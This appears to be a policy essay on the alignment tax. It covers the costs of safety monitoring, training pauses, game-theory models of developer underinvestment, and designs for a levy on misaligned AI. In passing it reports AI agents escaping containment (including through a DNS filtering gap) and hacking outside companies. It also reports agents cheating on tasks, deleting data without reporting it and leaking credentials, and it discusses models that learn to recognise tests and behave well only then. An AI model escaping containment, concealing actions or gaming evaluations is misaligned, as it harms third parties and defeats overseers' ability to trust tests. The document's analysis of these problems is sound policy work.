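In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI found it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response and some of its costs.

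The clearest figure is for a monitoring system that OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

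Monitoring doesn't change the model, so the 20 percent is already a cost at equal capability. But it applies only to the monitored work. If a quarter of a company's inference were monitored, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total. OpenAI did not say what share of its inference was monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring, so for now it is a development expense and not a higher price for the product.

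The monitoring expense is part of the cost to OpenAI of not yet having solved alignment. A company with perfectly aligned models could do without much of the system, and a company that didn't care how its models behaved would have no use for it. Some people might still not call the expense an alignment tax, because monitoring doesn't align a model but lets a company use one that it can't fully trust.

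OpenAI also lost time. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it tested and strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It said that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

A wider pause followed in September. On the 20th, a research model meant to work without internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches web names to addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone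 stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

Eleven days is short compared with the nine months that InstructGPT took. At the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency given earlier, a developer that falls 11 days behind could catch up with 5 to 6 percent more compute. If August's two weeks also delayed everything, the developer would need about 13 percent more.

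These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Researchers presumably did useful work during the pauses, so progress may have been delayed by less than the length of the pauses. But OpenAI also abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one, and the calculation leaves out the compute already used on the old run. The delay may also recur, since OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

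How much a delay sets a developer back also depends on what its competitors do in the meantime. In August, Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI later said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### Alignment work that pays for itself

If alignment costs a developer *c* and customers pay *b* more for the aligned product, the net tax is *c* − *b*. When *b* is larger than *c*, the developer has a negative alignment tax.

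InstructGPT is the standard example of a negative alignment tax. Leike explains that pretrained models are hard to use "because they aren't trying to help you", so OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to align the model even if nobody there had worried about safety.

The argument may become stronger as AI systems do longer tasks without supervision. OpenAI's alignment work in August 2026 included training models to be more honest about what they had done and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in the programs that grade them. An agent that tricks the tests instead of repairing a customer's software is a bad product. So is the OpenAI model that, according to TechSpot, published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. People who rely on agents have reason to pay for one that doesn't cheat or expose their credentials.

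But customers pay for benefits they notice. Suppose a precaution adds 20 percent to the cost of running a model and prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 1 percent chance of happening each year. In 99 years out of 100, a company that takes the precaution sells the same service as a rival that doesn't, but spends more to run it. Its customers see no benefit, so *b* is close to zero and the tax is close to the full 20 percent. The InstructGPT result doesn't apply to this case, because it concerns unhelpful answers, which are frequent and obvious.

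Customers can also prefer worse behavior. A user may like a model that repeats their opinions more than one that disagrees, so a company that trains its model to be candid could lose sales. The objection therefore applies to everyday conduct as well as to rare disasters.

In 2026, breaches by AI agents were common enough to interrupt OpenAI's research twice and prompt a Senate investigation. If better containment would have prevented a two-week stoppage, some of it may have paid for itself. A company's commercial motive to improve containment grows with the number of accidents it has had. That motive offers much less protection against a disaster with no smaller versions to learn from, which is the case that worries many safety researchers most.

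### Research that makes AI safer without making it more capable

Capability-neutral research makes AI systems safer without making them more capable. The same training can do both, so a developer may describe a capability improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and proposes a way to detect it.

They collected the scores of 26 models tuned for conversation on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and found the single weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. It explained about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two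 rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to be less safe.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences in conversation. It was 82.2 percent for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognize ordinary moral considerations, and 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA. A company could raise all three scores by training a larger model with no attention to safety.

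Tests of a model's tendencies gave very different results from tests of its knowledge. The correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy, which means repeating a user's preferred answer, was −66.8 percent, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation was −49.9 percent on MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventures to test whether an agent seeks power and causes harm. Three tests of social bias had correlations between −37 and 33 percent. Scale alone is unlikely to improve results on any of these tests.

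Ren and colleagues' method works well for detecting bad evidence of safety progress, but it can't establish how a piece of research affects capability. It compares different models, and measuring the effect of a training method requires comparing one model before and after training. For example, ABS-Align raised TruthfulQA scores by at least nine points and barely changed scores on the other tests, even though TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with capability across models. Ren and colleagues recognize a similar problem with the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates. It may isolate good calibration when researchers compare methods on one model, but across models it mostly measures how many answers are right.

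With that caution, we can roughly sort the main kinds of alignment research. Preference training is the least neutral. People prefer competent answers, so training a model to produce preferred answers partly trains it to be more useful, as with InstructGPT. Its benefits are also the easiest to sell. It can still reduce some skills, such as translation, and it can cover behavior that has little to do with competence.

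Refusal training, by contrast, lowered reasoning accuracy in all of Huang and colleagues' experiments, and ABS-Align barely changed most scores. Neither result gives much reason to fear that teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests will make it more capable, although the TruthfulQA results show that safety training can have useful side effects.

Robustness work aims to keep a model's behavior reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Ren and colleagues cite methods that improved robustness markedly without necessarily raising general capability. That supports treating some robustness work as neutral, but not all of it, because a more capable model may also be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

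Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Studying these workings doesn't change the model, and OpenAI's classifiers use internal activity to catch misbehavior without making the model better at its tasks. A good explanation could still help engineers build stronger systems later. It can also help people remove safeguards. The edit used in *Who Pays More for Safety?* depends on the discovery of the refusal direction, so research can make misuse easier without making models more capable.

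It is less clear whether keeping a model's reasoning readable reduces its capability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines how much the written reasoning of small models reveals about their actual reasoning as they learn to solve problems with checkable answers. This property, called monitorability, had a weak and inconsistent relation to capability. As Qwen3-4B became more capable, its written reasoning became less informative in mathematics but more informative in programming. One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions was highly monitorable but did substantially worse on its tasks. A developer might recover such a loss by letting the readable model reason for longer, in which case the alignment tax would be the extra compute.

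The sorting matters for public spending. Suppose a government pays $5 million toward a $10 million preference-training project that a company would have carried out anyway. The public gets no additional alignment, and the company can spend the $5 million it saved on something else, such as a larger training run. Even if the subsidy leads to more preference training, that training may make the model more capable and so increase its need for safety work.

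Excluding all research that raises capability would be a mistake, though, because a technique that makes agents much more honest and slightly better at programming could reduce the danger overall. Ren and colleagues ask whether research improves safety disproportionately, which is a more sensible standard than requiring no effect on capability. By that standard, the best candidates for public money are precautions that customers won't pay for, such as containment, monitoring and protection against rare attacks. A company applying for the money would still have an incentive to present preference training as safety research, and a better MT-Bench score would appear to support the application.

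## Why developers may not pay the cost on their own

Precautions that customers won't pay for are a good use of public money only if developers wouldn't take them anyway. The argument that developers will take too few of them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At equal capability, an aligned system costs its developer more than an unaligned one.
2. Much of the harm from a misaligned system falls on people other than the developer and its customers.
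3. A developer that bears the cost loses customers to rivals that don't.
4. Developers therefore spend less on alignment than would be best for everyone.

Competition makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause. Leike points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a company without rivals earns more from a model that performs better and goes on sale sooner. He thinks companies in a highly competitive market can't bear a large alignment tax unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them.

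### Why the market might correct itself

The first premise is incomplete because buyers value reliability. A business that lets an AI agent keep its accounts will pay more for one that doesn't invent figures, so alignment may pay for itself, as it did with InstructGPT. But buyers mostly want reliability that benefits them. An airline passenger will pay for a plane that doesn't crash but has little reason to pay for one that is quiet over other people's houses. Likewise, someone who sends an agent to buy concert tickets may never learn that it overloaded the seller's website.

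A recent case illustrates the second premise. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company was involved in the test the agents were taking. But OpenAI suffered too, because it had to pause its training. In a large enough disaster, a developer's owners and staff would also be among the victims.

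This exposure gives developers a reason to be cautious, but usually not a strong enough one. Suppose a $30 million precaution would prevent $100 million of harm, of which $10 million would fall on the developer. Society as a whole would gain $70 million from the precaution, but the developer would lose $20 million. Extinction is the extreme case, since the people who run AI companies would lose everything but would be only a tiny fraction of those who died.

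Lawsuits and reputation could give developers enough reason to pay. A court can order a developer to compensate its victims, which works like a levy charged after the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says he believes good conduct spreads through a "Race to the Top" in which recruits, customers and the media reward responsible companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

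A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judged that the July break-ins did minimal economic damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a company worth $50 billion caused $300 billion of harm, it could not pay for $250 billion of it. Companies also gain reputation from practices that outsiders can see. Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He adds that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

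### A game with two developers

A simple game combines these premises, using invented numbers in millions of dollars. Two developers each decide whether to pay for alignment. If neither pays, each makes a profit of 50. Alignment costs 5, so if both pay, each makes 45. A developer that pays alone also loses customers worth 10 to its rival, so it makes 35 and the rival makes 60. Each unaligned system costs the public 20.

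| Who pays for alignment | Developers' profits | Cost to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 + 45 | 0 | 90 |
| One | 35 + 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Neither | 50 + 50 | 40 | 60 |

Each developer makes 15 more by not paying, whatever the other does. It makes 60 instead of 45 if the rival pays, and 50 instead of 35 if the rival doesn't. If they care only about profit, neither will pay, and the total will be 60 when it could have been 90.

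A levy above 15 on each unaligned system would lead both developers to align. The Pigouvian rate is 20, the harm each unaligned system does. At that rate, both developers align, make 45 each and pay no levy. A levy of 10 would leave both systems unaligned. The government would collect 20, and the total would still be 60.

A mandate works too, if the government enforces it well enough that the expected penalty is above 15. A fine of 20 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but if they catch only one in four, the fine has to be more than 60.

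A developer that aligns its system alone loses 15, of which 5 is the cost of alignment and 10 is business that moves to the rival. A Pigouvian levy, which is set equal to the harm, can therefore be too low. If each unaligned system did only 10 of harm, the total would still be higher with both systems aligned (90) than with neither (80), but a levy of 10 would not lead either developer to align. The game leaves out what customers get from the products. If they have good reasons to prefer the unaligned one, they also lose something when both systems are aligned, and the case for intervening is weaker.

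#### When developers would want a rule

Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down together, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. The game above is not a prisoner's dilemma for the developers, because they make 50 each if neither aligns and 45 each if both do. They would therefore reject an agreement to align even if someone offered to enforce it.

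That changes if the developers bear some of the harm. Suppose each unaligned system also costs each developer 5, through lost public trust or the risk of a disaster that reaches them as well. Each developer now makes 40 if neither aligns and 45 if both do, so both would prefer that they both align. But a developer still gains 10 by not aligning: it makes 55 instead of 45 if its rival aligns, and 40 instead of 30 if its rival doesn't. Whenever this extra cost is between 2.5 and 15, developers would welcome a rule that made everyone align, but would not align without it. If the cost is above 15, they would align even without a rule.

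Companies that compete year after year might align their AI without a rule, each for as long as the other does. In the version with the extra cost, a developer that stops aligning first gains 10 at once and loses 5 in every later round, so it comes out ahead only if fewer than two later rounds remain. A company might expect so few rounds if it thinks the first developer to automate AI research will win for good. The companies would also need to be able to check on each other and cooperate legally. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing, even where the benefit is clear.

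Giving developers more resources can improve safety in some markets, especially those with few competitors, according to a University of Chicago working paper described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. With more resources, developers can work on safety and capability together. The researchers suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, and say that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". The two-developer game doesn't capture this effect, because adding the same sum to every profit wouldn't change either developer's choice.

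### How large the shortfall might be

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose tax incentives for safety work in *Racing to Safety*. They say AI labs spend "tens to hundreds of times more" on capability than on safety, but their abstract gives no figures or method for this ratio. In the abstract of a 2025 draft, Arbel and co-authors call safety investment "anemic" and give no ratio.

Any such ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety. Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 implies a ratio of between 5 and 20 to one, but much of that work was ordinary product development. Counting only precautions against rare disasters would give a far higher ratio. These ratios also leave out lost time, since a two-week pause can be expensive without appearing in any safety budget. "Tens to hundreds" is therefore a rough impression. Even an exact ratio wouldn't show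 that developers underinvest in safety without some idea of how much they should spend.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate that amount for society as a whole. In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If people spend *x* on reducing it, the probability of extinction is

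δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−*αx*),

where δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and *α* is how effectively money removes it. The first dollars help most, and no amount of spending can bring the risk below (1 − φ)δ₀.

In Jones's baseline case, the initial risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 percent of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation.

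The numbers are so large because the calculation places a high value on each life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

Because the parameters are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and exactly zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, it buys about three dollars' worth in the baseline, so the best amount falls to zero if spending is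 five times less effective or the initial risk is 0.1 percent. Jones assumes how effective the spending is, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a much lower value.

Because the first dollar has a threefold return for society, a developer that expects to receive less than a third of the benefit gets back less than a dollar for it. If the developer considers only its own interests, it will spend nothing, even though the best amount for society is 15.8 percent of GDP. Jones writes that the labs' actions have "huge externalities".

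One percent of US GDP is about $850 per person, or close to $300 billion a year. If labs spent ten times as much on capability as on safety, the low end of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range, they would have to spend $3 trillion a year on capability before their safety spending reached $300 billion. They spend far less than that. Governments can also spend money to reduce the risk, but they would have to cover most of the difference. So if the ratio is even roughly right, there is a large shortfall in about two-thirds of Jones's runs and none in the remaining third, where the best amount to spend is zero.

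#### How often agents cheat

The behavior of models on sale shows more directly, though more narrowly, what developers have achieved. For the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, researchers measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

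| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and both companies compete at the top of the market. A developer can evidently make cheating rare and still sell its models, which supports the view that buyers reward reliability. But some companies still sell models that cheat in more than half of their runs, even though the market should be good at correcting this fault, since cheating on ordinary tasks mainly hurts the customer.

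The differences don't measure spending or effort. Google DeepMind's results range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and its worst model comes from an earlier generation, so newer methods may explain part of the gap. The harm may also spread beyond customers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

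### Developers who ask to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Leike, who now works at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

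Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would likely make this kind of request, because they would gain from a common limit but lose by adopting it alone. However, signing required little of the signatories. The letter, which had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so, asks for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It doesn't commit any company to slowing down.

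In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He proposed three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have so they can check a company's safety practices, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third would require agreements with authoritarian governments. The step Anthropic committed to alone probably costs much less than slowing down, which it left to collective action.

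By the end of November, Anthropic had accepted larger costs. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It was also delaying the training of its latest model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Amodei says that Anthropic had already given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead many times, although he still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

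These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the game, in which no developer ever accepts an alignment tax on its own. But Anthropic, which made them, was also developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to a group's finding reported on 5 November in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he objects to trusting the industry to regulate itself.

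A leading company can slow down more easily than one that is behind, and a limit on everyone would help the leader stay ahead. Amodei's appeal could therefore be both sincere and good for Anthropic. Whatever the motive, a company that acts alone solves only part of the problem. In the original game, one developer's decision to align raises the total from 60 to 75, but its rival still makes 15 more by not following.

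## What a levy on unaligned systems could be charged on

A levy above 15 would make both developers in that game align their systems, but only because the government knows which systems are unaligned. A real tax authority needs a tax base, which is something it can measure and tax. The base could be a company's revenue, the compute it uses, the amount of text its models produce or a score for how misaligned its models are.

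The main test of a tax base for this levy is whether a developer can cut its bill by making its system better aligned. If the developer can pay less only by building, selling or computing less, the levy may still raise money or slow AI development, but it gives the developer no reason to prefer the aligned version of a product to the unaligned one.

### Revenue multiplied by misalignment

The most direct proposal puts misalignment into the formula. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya and colleagues suggest a levy of

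*T* = *R* × *M*,

where *R* is the revenue an AI system earns and *M* is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. A completely misaligned system owes everything it earns.

The developer of a system with annual revenue of $10 billion and an *M* of 0.3 owes $3 billion. Lowering *M* to 0.1 would cut the levy to $1 billion, so the developer would spend up to $2 billion a year to do it. Leaving other costs aside, it would also accept losing customers who bring in up to 22 percent of its revenue. It keeps $7 billion after the levy at 0.3, and would keep the same amount at 0.1 on revenue of about $7.8 billion.

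For a start-up with revenue of $10 million, the same improvement is worth only $2 million a year. Leike guessed that aligning a small model takes about as much effort as aligning a large one, so the start-up might pay the levy where a large company would do the work. Konya and colleagues use revenue as a rough measure of how much a system affects the world, which would justify being more lenient with small companies. But an agent from a small company can still break into somebody's servers.

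They also mention a non-linear version, such as squaring *M*, in which each further step of misalignment costs more than the one before. On revenue of $10 billion, cutting *M* from 0.9 to 0.7 would then save $3.2 billion instead of $2 billion, but cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 would save only $0.8 billion. The incentive to reduce misalignment would therefore weaken as a system got closer to being aligned. That suits a harm like cheating on office tasks, which is a minor nuisance when it is rare, but not a disaster that would do great damage even if it happened only once.

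Probably no price would be right for the worst cases. Konya and colleagues say in a footnote that the harm from a misaligned superintelligence may arguably tend toward infinity. They say it is unclear what form an infinite tax should take, and they limit their proposal to less powerful systems.

The formula can charge too little even when the likely damage is finite, because *T* can't exceed *R*. A system that earns $10 billion a year would never owe more than that, even if it were likely to cause $300 billion of damage. A company that expects to dominate a much larger market later might pay all its revenue in levies and keep operating on its investors' money. Leading developers already depend on investors to some extent. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as unprofitable. A government could raise the levy by multiplying the formula by a constant.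 With a constant of five, the levy would take all of a system's revenue at an *M* of 0.2, and above that it would in effect be a ban on selling the system.

#### Systems that earn nothing

Some dangerous systems earn no revenue for the formula to multiply. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, not selling their work. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's published charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released. The November model scored well above the best one Anthropic was selling. If a company uses such a model only for its own research, it owes nothing under the formula, however misaligned the model is.

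One way to close this gap would be to replace *R* with the market price of the compute a system uses whenever that price is higher than the system's revenue. The levy on an internal research system that used $3 billion of compute and had an *M* of 0.2 would then be $600 million. The authority would need to know how much compute each internal system used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how labs allocate compute, how much of their AI research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their agents. These figures would show how heavily a lab relied on its internal systems, but not how well aligned those systems were.

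Adding compute to the formula would also help with models that a developer gives away. Konya and colleagues accept that their tax works only on organizations that want profit, which leaves out collective open-source projects and governments. With compute included, anyone who ran a misaligned model would owe the levy, even if the model itself was free.

Revenue from AI can also be hard to identify. A company that builds a model into its search engine or office software may earn a great deal from it without charging for it separately. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar difficulty with taxing AI profits. A government could require companies to report the share that comes from AI, or to put their AI activities in a separate subsidiary. If it required a subsidiary, officials would have to check that the parent company paid it a realistic price.

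### Giving misalignment a number

*M* is much harder to establish than *R*. Konya and colleagues would compare an AI system with what they call the will of humanity. A representative sample of people from every country would write statements about the future they want and vote on one another's statements. The votes would form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Nobody could vote on everything, so a model would predict the missing votes. A language model would then predict the effects of the AI system's actions and rate how well those effects fit each statement.

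An aggregation rule would have to turn all these judgments into one score. Konya and colleagues deliberately don't choose a rule, and they list how to calculate alignment reliably as an open problem. If 60 percent of people welcome an effect and 40 percent oppose it, a rule that follows the majority gives an *M* of 0, while one that counts the share of people opposed gives 0.4. On revenue of $10 billion, the difference is $4 billion.

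The score also depends on forecasts, and Konya and colleagues note that their method is reliable only for actions whose effects the model can predict accurately. It would therefore be least reliable for new kinds of action by very capable systems, which a tax authority would most want to measure well.

This method measures how well a system fits what people in general want, not what its operator wants. A model that helped its operator defraud pensioners would score badly, even though it did what the operator wanted. That is the right standard for a levy on harm to outsiders, but a developer would then pay for effects that people merely disagree about, as well as for losing control of its agents.

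A government could instead base *M* on tests of behavior. The cheating rates that Gray Swan published in December 2026 are already on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If they served as *M*, a company earning $10 billion from GPT-6.2 Astra would owe $80 million, and one earning the same from Gemini 3.8 Flash would owe $6.28 billion. These rates would be a poor base on their own, because they cover ordinary tasks and are weak evidence of the risk of rare, serious harm. OpenAI had the lowest rate, for example, even though its agents had broken into two other companies a few months earlier.

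A levy based on the tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness that Ren and colleagues examined could reward developers for size rather than alignment, because it would tend to fall whenever they trained a larger model. The tests of tendencies in the same study, such as sycophancy and power-seeking, are better candidates.

#### When the score decides the bill

Once a score is worth $2 billion, a developer has a strong reason to raise it even if the model becomes no better aligned. It could train the model on questions like those in the test. Or the model could learn to recognize tests and behave well during them, as some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, but a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behavior only in situations that looked like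 tests.

The effect on the levy is simple to calculate. If a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real tasks, but recognizes a share *q* of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those, its measured misalignment is

*M* = (1 − *q*)*m*.

A model that misbehaves in 30 percent of real tasks, but recognizes two-thirds of the tests and behaves well on those, has a measured *M* of 0.1. Its developer saves the same $2 billion as a developer that has actually aligned its model.

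Outside evaluators already have trouble measuring capability. That should be easier than measuring alignment, because solving a hard problem shows that a model can solve it, while good behavior in a test doesn't show that the model will behave well elsewhere. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

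Better access to companies reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a study of research speed, not alignment, in which Anthropic gave outsiders extensive access. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A tax authority could keep such evidence confidential, as it does with ordinary tax returns, but then the public and rival companies couldn't check why one developer's *M* was 0.1 and another's was 0.3.

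#### Random audits and wide bands

Random audits would make both kinds of gaming harder. Officials could draw tasks from the records of a system's use and examine what it did, instead of relying on a test. The system could not behave differently for the audit, because it would have finished the work before officials picked it.

The penalty has to allow for the chance that no audit takes place. Take a company that has got its measured *M* down from 0.3 to 0.1 by gaming the tests. It avoids $2 billion if nobody audits it. If an audit reveals the true figure, it pays the $2 billion plus a penalty of *f* times that amount. With an audit probability of *p*, gaming the tests doesn't pay as long as

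*f* ≥ (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

If officials audit the company one year in five, the penalty has to be at least four times the unpaid levy, which is $8 billion. Together with the $3 billion it should have paid, the company would owe more than its revenue. If they audit it every other year, a $2 billion penalty is enough. For very large levies, frequent audits are therefore more realistic than enormous fines.

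Audits also have sampling error. If a system misbehaves in 10 percent of its tasks and officials examine 1,000 of them, their estimate will usually fall between about 8 and 12 percent. On revenue of $10 billion, the two ends of that range differ by nearly $400 million, enough to cause legal disputes every year.

Wide scoring bands would avoid many of these disputes. With bands 0.2 wide, each charged at its midpoint, systems measured at 0.08 and 0.12 would both pay as if *M* were 0.1. A developer in the middle of a band would gain nothing from a small artificial improvement, but a company near the edge could save $2 billion by getting its score from 0.21 to 0.19. Faivre and Cen warn that companies often respond to such cutoffs with large adjustments that do little to reduce the harm. Bands would make the levy easier to administer, but auditors would still have to catch cheating.

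Neither remedy works for very rare misbehavior. If a model attempts something catastrophic once in ten million tasks, an audit of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an attempt. Such a levy can only charge for the misbehavior that officials can find, and they would have to hope that reducing it also reduces the rest.

### Charging for something easier to measure

Most proposals for taxing AI avoid *M* and use a proxy that officials can already meter or find in a company's accounts. Faivre and Cen say a government has to decide what the tax is for, what to charge it on, who is legally liable, who sends in the money, which legal form the tax takes, its rate and exemptions, and how to spend the proceeds. They put the purpose first because it affects all the other choices.

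One argument is that a levy meant to change behavior should be charged on something as close as possible to the harmful activity, and something the taxpayer can still reduce. If the levy is meant to share AI's gains or pay for oversight, profits or revenue may be a better base, even though they aren't tied to any particular harm. A levy can still reduce the harmful activity if the company passes it on to customers, because higher prices reduce demand.

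Faivre and Cen suggest charging users when the harm grows with use, and charging developers when the harm comes from a system's existence. A tax on chatbot subscriptions, for example, would do little about a dangerous model that is never released.

The table compares the main candidates.

| Tax base | Who would normally owe it | An easy way to pay less | Effect of better alignment on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
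| Revenue × misalignment | Developer | Keep the system in-house or train to the test | Lowers it |
| Compute | Data center operator or its customer | Compute in another country | Often raises it |
| Tokens | Company selling the model | Run a private copy | Can raise it |
| Training data | Developer or data collector | Use synthetic data | Depends on the method |
| Profits | Profitable companies | Move profits abroad | Little or none |
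| Advance beyond the frontier | Most capable developer | Hide or delay the advance | None |

#### Compute

Compute is an attractive base for a levy because large data centers are hard to hide and their electricity use is already metered. A government could charge a sales tax on computing time, but companies with their own data centers would escape it unless it also covered internal use. A charge on data centers' electricity would cover all their AI computing, including training, but also a lot of computing unrelated to AI. Either would give companies a reason to move their computing to places with lower taxes.

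Compute does badly on the main criterion. In the earlier invented example, the unaligned product costs $50 million to run, and the aligned one costs $65 million because it needs 30 percent more inference compute. A 20 percent levy on compute adds $10 million to the first and $13 million to the second. The gap in running costs grows from $15 million to $18 million, so the levy makes leaving alignment out more attractive. The levy would also fall on monitoring systems like OpenAI's.

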